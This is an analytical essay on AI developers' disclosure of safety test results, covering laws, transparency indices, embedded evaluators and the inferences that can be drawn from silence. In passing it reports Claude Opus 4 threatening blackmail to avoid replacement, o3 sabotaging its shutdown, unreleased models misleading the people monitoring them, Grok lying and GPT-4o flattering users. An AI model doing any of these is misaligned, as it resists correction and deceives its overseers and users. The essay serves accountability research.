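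### Labels, rankings and hygiene grades

Jin and colleagues cite three other field studies showing that sellers often stay silent, but these are less informative about how buyers interpret the silence. Mathios (2000) studied salad dressing, which, like many foods, didn't always carry nutrition information until the law required it. Luca and Smith (2015) found that many business schools publicised only the rankings in which they did well. Bederson and colleagues (2018) found that many restaurants didn't post their hygiene grades unless they had to.

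A salad dressing maker can't easily cite ignorance or cost as a reason for not disclosing fat content, because it knows its own recipe and has to print a label anyway. But some shoppers prefer a rich dressing and others never read the label, so a manufacturer may leave out the fat content without expecting to fool anyone. These differences in taste break the theorem's assumption that everyone agrees on what "better" means.

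Other organisations publish business school rankings, so there is no doubt that the evidence exists, and a school that doesn't mention a poor ranking isn't really hiding it. Applicants can look it up, so the school's silence mainly affects those who don't. This is closer to picking favourable rankings than to concealment, and applicants could allow for it if they knew how many rankings there were.

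Restaurant hygiene grades come closest to the theorem's conditions. An inspector has already graded the restaurant, some cities send a card that the owner only has to post on the door, and nearly every diner prefers a clean kitchen. Missing cards are therefore hard to explain by the expense or effort of posting them, or by doubt about whether a grade exists. A likely explanation is that some diners are naive and don't infer a bad grade from a missing card.

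Yet Bederson and colleagues also report evidence of *countersignaling*, in which a party with a strong reputation withholds good evidence to set itself apart from ordinary competitors that need it. A celebrated restaurant, for example, might feel that posting a card on its door is beneath it. If enough of the best restaurants do this, it is reasonable for diners not to assume the worst about a missing card, and the lack of unraveling does not by itself prove that they are naive.

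## What must AI developers disclose, and what do they leave out?

AI developers mostly test their own models, and until recently they alone decided which results to publish. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish a summary of their risk tests when they release a very large new model. New York and the European Union have similar rules. But companies can still leave out most of the detail, and they have to tell the public almost nothing about models they use only internally.

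### Tests and system cards

Developers test a model many times before releasing it. Some tests measure useful abilities such as coding and mathematics. Others look for dangers, such as whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, whether users can trick it into ignoring its safety rules, and whether it deceives the people it works for. Staff often run the same test on several unfinished versions, and the score can depend heavily on how hard they try to draw out the model's abilities. A developer therefore has many more results than it could usefully publish and must choose which ones to disclose.

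The main public record is the system card (some companies call it a model card), which a developer publishes with a model to report its capabilities, risks and test results. Even disclosed information can be easy to miss. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, argues that under OpenAI's own policy this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the policy's standard. OpenAI said that the policy was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work on their own for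 long periods, an ability it says it has no robust way to test for.

The best source for comparing companies is an annual scorecard, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. One indicator is whether the company tests a model's capabilities before release and publishes the results at release. Another is whether it does the same for risks. Twelve companies passed the first, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) passed the second.

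| What companies disclosed | Capabilities | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| A list of the capabilities they trained for, or the risks they considered | 7 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Results of tests before release, published at release | 12 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
| Code and prompts that let outsiders repeat the tests | 2 of 13 | 1 of 13 |
| Average score on the whole topic | 40% | 32% |

At least five companies, then, named risks they had considered but published no test results for them at release. They may still have run tests, since a company that published its results a month later would be counted too. According to Wan and colleagues, the gap exists because good capability results help to sell a model, while risk results could help someone sue. None of the 13 companies disclosed how far the questions in its capability tests overlapped with its training data, so outsiders can't tell how many of the answers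 a model had already seen.

The average score on the index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but much of the drop could be due to changes in the index. More than half of the 2025 indicators were new, and Wan and colleagues had made several of the old ones stricter. Still, some companies did stop disclosing certain information. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it didn't.

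The 2025 edition is the latest on Stanford CRFM's project page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). It covers the companies' main models as of May 2025, such as Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, now well out of date. There is little sign of a turnaround since. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also describes results on responsible-AI benchmarks as rare for the most advanced models.

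Most of the leading developers have also published a safety framework, a policy on how they will look for catastrophic risks and what they will do about them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of these against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Scores for commitments to share test results ranged from 0% to 77%. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings independently and without suppression, so all of them scored zero on that criterion.

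Stelling and colleagues rated companies' written promises rather than their behaviour, so a company may let evaluators publish freely without having promised to. But without that promise, when an evaluator tests a model and publishes nothing, readers can't tell whether it found nothing worth reporting or the company stopped it from publishing.

### Deep Think and Grok

On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model works for longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the standard Gemini 3 Pro. Some of the gap probably comes from the extra working time, so it may overstate how much the underlying model had improved. In its safety framework, Google commits to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

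The Midas Project, a watchdog group Gallagher was writing for, asked Google whether it had published any. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the existing Gemini 3 Pro model, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group followed up, the spokesperson said that Google had run further safety evaluations and that these had shown the model to be safe to release.

A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update. If so, the public had used an unannounced model for a week while Google pointed to tests of the previous one. The inference is plausible, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

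Even if Gallagher is right, Google may have kept to its framework. It had promised to run evaluations, but Stelling and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's framework contained no commitment to publish the results. California's law would have been a bigger problem, because it requires a public report on the day a company releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, if the model is large enough to be covered. Either way, Google's second answer confirmed that further results existed, but outsiders had only the company's word for what they meant.

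In xAI's case, the bad result was public. In August 2025, the company published a framework with an unusually clear limit. It would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to contradict what they otherwise state as true. One week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that a model that writes and runs code on its own is arguably more likely to escape human control than one that only chats.

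xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but the comparison with the limit makes sense only if it is the rate of lying.) A score that close to the limit is weak evidence of being under it. On a test with 1,000 questions, a model that really lies half the time would score 49% or less about a quarter of the time by luck. A developer that can test several versions and release whichever it likes has even better odds.

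### What the law makes them publish

Three sets of rules now cover the largest developers.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| **What the public gets** | The company's safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments and their results | Much the same | Summaries of the framework and of a report on each model, but only where assessing or reducing serious risks requires them |
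| **What the company may leave out** | Trade secrets, and anything whose release would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Much the same | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken its safeguards |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

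SB 53 applies only to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, so a model trained with fewer is outside the law, however capable it is. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework, summarise risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't prescribe the tests or require developers to disclose the full results.

The provision on redactions may matter more than any of this. A company that removes something from a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the unredacted version for five years. In the Dye model, a party with bad evidence can stay silent and look like a party that has none. A labelled redaction shows that the company has the information, so it can't pass as having none, at least for whatever it originally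 put in the document. The five-year rule also makes it harder to destroy files between lawsuits, as British American Tobacco's Australian company did.

New York legislators amended the RAISE Act to bring it close to California's law. One difference is that developers must report serious safety incidents to New York within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and a developer can show that it complies by signing the code of practice. Signatories send their frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office almost entirely unredacted, but the public may get only a summary. People who find little public information about a model therefore can't conclude that the regulator also has little.

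The penalties differ greatly in size. Gallagher reports that Anthropic was approaching revenue of $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that level, a $1 million fine would equal about 26 minutes of revenue, while a fine of 3% of annual turnover would be $600 million. California's SB 53 also penalizes companies for breaking their own frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation when the commitments are vague.

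Companies can respond by promising less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with it. According to Gallagher, this document was much thinner than the company's existing Responsible Scaling Policy, which remained voluntary. In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped that policy's central commitment, which was to pause development if it couldn't meet its own safety thresholds.

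Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the policy, said a reason for the change was that the old version had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because the alternative was a ruinous slowdown. He didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. But a rule that makes one test result very damaging to a company gives the company a reason to doubt that result, or to avoid getting it, before deciding whether to publish it.

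Gallagher proposes having an expert body write the standards, as in accounting. The policy analyst Dean Ball has defended SB 53's light touch, arguing that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to know which standards are best.

### When a missing test result makes a product defective

The EU's new Product Liability Directive also puts pressure on developers. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly includes software and AI systems. Someone who sues under it must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Articles 9 and 10 address the problem that this proof may be in the developer's files.

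Suppose a household-advice app tells a user to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes injure her.

1. She sues the developer and presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the conversation and her medical records. She doesn't have to prove at this stage that the app was defective.
2. At her request, the court orders the developer to disclose relevant evidence that it has at its disposal, which might include its tests for dangerous household advice. The court must keep the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who may read the documents.
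3. If the developer fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the app was defective.
4. The developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the app was as safe as people were entitled to expect.

Unlike the US federal rule on lost electronic evidence, step 3 doesn't require intent to deprive another party of the evidence. Even a developer with good results could lose by refusing to hand them over.

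The presumption covers only the defect. The user still has to show that she was injured and that the app caused the injury, though the court will presume causation if the injury is typical of the defect she has established. Even when the developer has disclosed everything, the directive requires the court to presume a defect or a causal link if she shows that it is likely and the technology is so complex that proving her case would be excessively difficult.

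The duty has large gaps. It covers evidence that the developer has, and the directive's preamble extends this to documents it can compile from existing data, but a developer that never tested for dangerous advice has no results to hand over. Only individuals can claim, and only for harms such as death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and lost data. A test of whether a model could help to build a weapon is unlikely to come up in such a case. The developer also discloses evidence only to the court and the other side, not to the public.

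Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a government is late, a claimant generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. The same refusal to disclose could therefore have different consequences in two countries, at least for a while. Models already on the market before the deadline stay under the old rules.

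### Models that never leave the building

Most of these duties begin when a company releases a model. Under SB 53, the public report is due when the developer makes a model available to outsiders, and the EU code ties its model reports to a launch on the European market. A company that uses a model only for its own research can avoid both reports.

California has some disclosure rules for such models. Large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. But the law exempts these summaries from public-records requests, so outsiders learn nothing from them.

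Most of what the public does know comes from leaks. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to these sources, both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and that proved difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They say the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for whoever is monitoring them. Some staff think the problems are fixable, while others want to keep future models inside the company or stop training new ones.

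Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's reply to Mills included a test result. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even when that is costly. Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for one recent model to allow more security work.

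The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones. But there is other evidence that the models exist. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Mills reports that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outsiders therefore know that powerful internal models exist and have good reason to think that tests of them have gone badly, but they don't know which tests, how often the models failed them, or what the companies changed afterwards.

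### Evaluators with a desk inside

A company can let an outsider see evidence that it won't publish. The nonprofit METR, which tests advanced AI models, has done the most work of this kind. In a pilot in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review confidential evidence. Each company then got a private report and could decide which of its confidential evidence METR might make public, but had no editorial control. The public version, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

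That statement is valuable to readers because outsiders normally can't tell whether a published report omitted a trade secret or its most alarming finding. Someone who has read both the published and unredacted versions can rule out the second possibility without revealing the secret. METR (2026) had taken a similar approach in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, working from the unredacted text and discussing what Anthropic had removed from the public version.

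In October 2026, Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk teams. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. It meant to make up for that by letting evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

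METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic has given up any right to block them. Anthropic can still require redactions in narrow categories that it set in advance. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report on the announcement, lists customer data, legally privileged material and the design of Anthropic's models as examples. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they are justified. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that the evaluators' expertise and the repeatability of their tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

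OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. A delay could matter as much as a redaction if OpenAI releases the model in the meantime.

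These arrangements and the wider pledge behind them are voluntary. Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reports that the White House has since given six companies until the end of December to hire outside auditors.

METR had deep access when it studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, but the company could redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories in the October announcement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, contains its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.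 METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. Seeing the evidence wouldn't have settled everything, because METR found that much of it was open to several interpretations.

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had released the report in August, and METR had read the private version as well. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

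*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

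The public statement gave Anthropic's best estimate of the speed-up accurately but vaguely, like the label "at least six" on Grossman's box of apples. If a developer wanted the public to think the speed-up was small but would say only that it was below 2, Grossman's buyers would assume it was just below 2. They would have been close to Anthropic's own estimate, but they would not have learned that the company thought the real figure might be higher.

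## What may outsiders conclude from an AI developer's silence?

Outsiders can usually conclude little about a test's result from a developer's silence. If a company releases a model and publishes nothing about whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, the test may have gone badly. But the company may also never have run the test, or may have withheld a reassuring result. Silence is strong evidence of a bad result only if outsiders have good reason to think that the company ran the test and would have published a good result.

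### Four explanations

It is easy to run together four conclusions that need different evidence.

| Conclusion | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The result was bad | Outside tests of the same model, leaks, or safeguards that would make little sense for a harmless model |
| The company ran no test | A signed statement, accounts from staff, or a list of tests that leaves this one out |
| The company is withholding the result for some other reason | Marked redactions, an evaluator who has read the result, or a record of withholding good results too |
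| The company broke a duty | The wording of the law or of the company's own promise |

A company that withholds a result breaks a promise only if it had promised to publish that result, whether the result was excellent or terrible.

Once a model is on the market, outsiders can test it without the developer's help. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) describes a May 2025 report by the research firm Palisade that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged its shutdown mechanism, even when told to allow the shutdown. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, did worst.

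According to *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), government agencies and independent evaluators mostly test models that already have their safeguards, possibly because they can't get access to versions without them. The developer's own result may therefore be the only evidence of what a model can do for someone who gets around the safeguards.

The result may also be late. In spring 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety results. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* complained that, in the meantime, nobody outside the company could tell whether Google had tested the model or whether the model was dangerous. If a company usually publishes a month after launch, its silence is weak evidence of anything on launch day but stronger evidence once the month has passed.

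### Three worked cases

The formula for the likelihood ratio of silence shows how much these differences matter. Suppose an outsider initially gives a model a 10% chance of doing badly on a safety test, and developers hide 90% of bad results (*h* = 0.9). All inputs here are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

| | Chance the test exists (*e*) | Share of good results withheld (*g*) | Likelihood ratio | Chance the truth is bad, after silence |
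|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The developer promised the test and usually publishes** | 0.95 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 41% |
| **Nobody knows whether the developer ran the test** | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 12% |
| **The developer promised the test, but developers often keep good results back** | 0.95 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% |

Even in the most suspicious case, the truth is more likely to be good than bad. The same numbers give the chance of each explanation:

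| | Hid a bad result | Hid a good result | Ran no test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Promised, usually publishes** | 39% | 39% | 23% |
| **Nobody knows** | 2% | 2% | 96% |
| **Promised, good results often kept back** | 13% | 79% | 8% |

In the first case, there is a 77% chance that the company is hiding a result, but only half of such hidden results are bad. If the company promised only to run the test, there is a 23% chance that it broke that promise. If it also promised to publish the result, it has certainly broken its word, and outsiders can say so without knowing anything about the model.

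The conclusion depends heavily on the starting estimate. In the first case, someone who began at 30% should end up at 73%, while someone who began at 1% should end up at only 6%. Outsiders who disagree about a silent company may do so because they started with different estimates of how dangerous its models were likely to be.

In practice, most silence about risk is probably closer to the second and third cases than to the first. Few of the companies in the 2025 transparency index published risk results at release, and publication is even rarer in China. China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, describes a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. The researchers could match a published safety result to only 31 of the models, and only nine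 had one at or before launch.

When so few developers publish, outsiders can learn little from any one developer's silence. Suppose again that 10% of the models are bad. Even if no developer had ever published a bad result, the lack of published results for a model would raise the probability that it is bad to at most 10.4%. This doesn't show that the models are safe, so outsiders who are worried about them need other evidence. The Chinese government probably has some in its files, because Chinese rules require security assessments before launch, though no binding national rule there explicitly covers the extreme risks that Western safety frameworks address.

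### Which excuses should count?

A reason for staying silent is a good excuse only to the extent that it would also lead a company to withhold a good result. In the formula, such a reason raises *g* as well as *h*.

A developer may be silent because it lacks the time to publish. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay based partly on conversations with current and former employees of AI companies, suggests that mundane reasons such as time and effort probably explain most of the safety research those companies don't publish. One senior Anthropic researcher described teams weighing how useful a paper would be against the work of publishing it. But adding a score to a system card takes much less work than writing a paper, so a large company can't blame lack of time for long if it doesn't report a test it has already run.

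Security is a good reason to withhold a test's questions and the model's answers, whatever the score, but a weaker reason to withhold the score itself. Telling the public that a model didn't help with making a nerve agent wouldn't help a terrorist, but explaining how a model did help might. Outsiders should therefore be slightly more suspicious of a company that cites security for withholding even the score than of one that cites it for withholding only the details.

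Developers often have a genuine need to protect trade secrets when they withhold information. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR compared Anthropic's full report with the public version. The redactions were fairly small and included how Anthropic filters its training data and how its models differ from one generation to the next. METR agreed that competitors could plausibly benefit from this information. But some of the redacted material also mattered to METR's judgement of the risk, including an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used to train the newer model.

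Fear of embarrassment, like fear of lawsuits, is a weak excuse for silence, because it mostly leads developers to withhold bad results. A former policy researcher at OpenAI told the essay's author that it was much harder to publish work there about a problem without also publishing a solution. Accounts differ on how common such pressure is. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company publishes most of its research on extreme risks, while Steven Adler, a former employee, recalled pushback on several projects. The essay also cites a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and had become wary of releasing work that helped competitors or made Gemini look worse than its rivals.

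An AI developer can use the same embargo to avoid helping competitors or to avoid looking bad. An outsider can't tell which reason kept a given paper back, and the company can always cite the more respectable one.

### A bad result for whom?

Audiences can disagree about which results are bad, though the argument so far has assumed that they agree. A model that is very good at finding flaws in software, for example, pleases investors and alarms regulators. The Chinese developer Z.ai reported that its GLM-5 model scored 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real programs. Anthropic used CyberGym to assess the risk from Claude Opus 4.7. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades nine AI companies, counted the test as a risk evaluation for Anthropic but not for Z.ai, which had presented it as a measure of ability.

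Government restrictions can give developers a reason to withhold evidence of strong capabilities. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. A competitor that saw this might hesitate to publish a very high hacking score that it would have boasted about a year earlier.

Suppose that a model's hacking skill is equally likely to be at any level from 1 to 5, and that investors who know the level value the developer at that number. A developer that publishes a result of 4 or 5 must add safeguards that cost 2, while regulators take no action against silent developers. In one equilibrium, developers at levels 3 and 5 publish and net 3 each. Developers at levels 1, 2 and 4 stay silent, and investors value each of them at the group's average of 2.33. A developer at level 4 would net only 2 by publishing,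 so it stays silent even though investors then can't distinguish it from developers at levels 1 and 2.

The silent developers here are the two with the weakest models and the one just over the regulator's threshold. If levels 4 and 5 are dangerous, 40% of all models are dangerous, but only 33% of the silent developers' models are. Silence therefore makes it slightly less likely that a developer's model is dangerous, because the most capable developer finds it worth paying for the safeguards and publishing. To interpret silence, an outsider has to ask which audience the developer cares about most and what that audience would do with the result.

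Some results aren't clearly good or bad. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Opus 4.7 had passed the company's threshold for helping to make known chemical or biological weapons, so it applied strong safeguards anyway. A company that withheld such a result would be hiding uncertainty rather than a failure.

Safeguards also change the result. Meta judged that its Muse Spark model reached its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological dangers without safeguards, but was at "moderate or lower" with them. Had Meta published only one of these findings, readers would have formed a very different impression. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of this kind, warns that reporting results only for models with safeguards makes them look less dangerous than they may be once someone gets around the safeguards. When a company publishes a reassuring result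 for the protected model, readers can easily miss that it has said nothing about the unprotected one.

### The penalty for candour

In May 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card. In one test, the company had given the model access to emails at a fictional firm. The emails showed that a newer system was about to replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. When testers prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences of its situation, it frequently threatened to expose the affair unless the engineer kept it running. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model a choice between accepting shutdown and manipulating someone.

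Headlines said the model would scheme and had "resorted to blackmail". Anthropic also faced a backlash on social media over another test, in which the model reported unethical users to the authorities, and some people said they now distrusted the company as well as the model. Goldman praised the disclosure but thought the reaction would probably make other companies less forthcoming.

Her examples don't show this, though it is plausible. Google published its Gemini 2.5 Pro model card late, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, before the blackmail story. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model. Anthropic kept publishing unflattering material. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz wrote that the company's August 2026 report contained a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that it hadn't needed to disclose. His opinion of Anthropic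 still improved moderately, on the assumption that it wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it".

A company that publishes a bad result will look worse than its silent rivals unless people assume the worst about every silent company. In the first worked case, outsiders should put the chance that a silent company has a bad result at 41%, and in the third at 14%. For a company that publishes a bad result, the chance is 100%. Even people who reason perfectly will therefore think worse of the company that publishes, and people who infer nothing from silence will think much worse of it.

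A finding from a deliberately extreme scenario reflects what the developer chose to test as well as how its model behaves. If only one company has run a blackmail test, or only one has published the result, the headlines can't show that its model is more prone to blackmail than others. The finding also doesn't prove that the product is unsafe when the company launched the model with stricter protections than any it had used before.

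The penalty also makes later silences harder to interpret. A company whose model is safe enough in practice may still hide an odd result for fear of a lurid headline. This raises *g* and gives the next silent company a better excuse.

### How raters grade missing information

Graders for the AI Safety Index have to decide how to score a company's silence. For the summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3 and gave it to seven outside experts. The experts graded nine companies from A to F in six areas, without fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. Most of the evidence came from the companies' own documents. Five of the companies also answered a survey, but xAI, which had answered before, did not.

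In the Risk Assessment area, experts judge how well companies test their main models for danger. The evidence sheets on biological and cyber risks have entries of several hundred words for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while the entries for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral read "Not Mentioned". The Current Harms area, by contrast, relies partly on safety benchmarks that outsiders run, so a company can't avoid a poor grade there by saying nothing.

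| | Risk Assessment | Current Harms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D− |
| xAI | D− | F |
| Z.ai | F | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C− |
| DeepSeek | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | F |

The three companies that disclosed the most about their testing also got the best or nearly the best grades on harms. But the four that failed Risk Assessment got grades from C− to F on harms. One expert found Alibaba's benchmark results stronger than expected. xAI published more about its tests than any of those four and still failed on harms. Experts criticised it there over reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors. An F for Risk Assessment is therefore a poor guide to how a company's model behaves, though it is a fair measure of how little the company has disclosed.

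The comparison is rough because Current Harms also covers privacy, watermarking, military work and past incidents, and because the institute describes benchmark scores as a floor. None of these shows whether a model could help with a biological weapon, the sort of danger the missing tests would have measured. A silent company's chatbot could behave well and still be very good at teaching chemistry to terrorists.

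The institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose. It is less careful in its headline findings, where it treats the failing overall grades as evidence of "inadequate safety", even though those grades are averages that include several areas in which a company that says little will score badly. It also states that no company conducts trials of how much its flagship model helps people do harm, but public documents could show only that no company had reported such a trial.

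The experts disagreed about missing evidence on whistleblowing. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that no retaliation had been reported at these companies. The lack of reports is weak evidence that no retaliation occurred, because when employees have no safe way to complain, their complaints are also less likely to reach the press.

Stanford's transparency index avoids having to interpret a developer's silence. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives the company a zero for not naming the main public datasets behind its model. The zero means only that OpenAI didn't disclose them, so readers don't have to guess whether the datasets were objectionable.

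### For and against presuming the worst

Transformer argued in 2025 that, without binding rules, transparency was the only workable check on AI companies. Outside experts can catch mistakes in testing that even well-meaning companies miss. OpenAI's tests, for example, did not catch an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. Officials and biosecurity experts also need warning as soon as a company learns that its model can explain new ways to make a biological weapon. Asking companies for that information burdens them much less than telling them how to build their models.

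These are arguments for demanding results, and a presumption against silent developers is one way to enforce the demand. Like Chief Justice Pratt's presumption, it could also become more accurate as developers respond to it. Suppose developers in the third worked case start publishing most of their good results because customers distrust anyone who doesn't. Then *g* falls from 0.6 to 0.1, and the chance that a silent developer has a bad result rises from 14% to 41%.

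A customer may also be right to reject a model over a fairly small chance that it is dangerous. If wrongly trusting a dangerous model would be four times as bad as wrongly rejecting a safe one, it makes sense to reject any model with more than a 20% chance of being dangerous. That rules out the silent developer in the first case, but not in the others. If it would be 20 times as bad, the cutoff is below 5%. The customer should then insist on seeing the result for any model that starts with a 10% chance of being dangerous, even if the developer's silence isn't suspicious.

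The main objection to a strong presumption is that it falls hardest on developers who have no results to disclose. In the second worked case, 96% of silent developers ran no test, and they can't prove it. Many would be small companies or academic groups. If the complaint is that they should have run the test, it is a complaint about neglect, and the remedy is a duty to test. Presuming a bad result would be inaccurate, and if the presumption covered any test a developer was known to have run, developers would have a reason to run fewer tests.

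A company could also always have published more tests. Even Meta's long report on Muse Spark left out manipulation, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. Someone who presumed the worst about every gap would condemn every developer without learning which were more dangerous. A gap in an otherwise full report deserves more attention than a gap in an empty one, because the company has shown it is willing to publish. But outsiders still need a reason to think it ran the missing test.

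Finally, if any published result is enough to overcome the presumption, developers have an incentive to publish weak ones. They could choose the easiest test on a topic, or stop trying to draw out a model's full abilities once it had scored reassuringly low. Outsiders might then be worse informed than if developers had published nothing.

### Making silence more informative

Raising only the chance that the test exists, or only the share of good results that developers publish, does surprisingly little. With the same 10% starting point and *h* = 0.9, the chance of a bad result after silence is:

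| | Developers withhold 60% of good results | Developers withhold 10% of good results |
|---|---|---|
| **20% chance the test exists** | 11% | 12% |
| **95% chance the test exists** | 14% | 41% |

Registering a test in advance mainly makes it more likely that the test exists. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a template for reporting AI evaluations, which includes whether the people who built a test first publicly registered their plans, such as what the test would measure and how they would choose or exclude tasks. Registration makes it harder to reinterpret a test after seeing the results. But to interpret a developer's silence, outsiders would also need to know in advance which models will be tested and when the results are due.

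As with medical trials, registration has to come before the results, but AI developers could cheat more easily. Testing a model is much quicker than running a drug trial, so a developer could try the test privately and register it only if the model did well. Registration would work best for tests that an outside body runs or that a developer must run on every large model.

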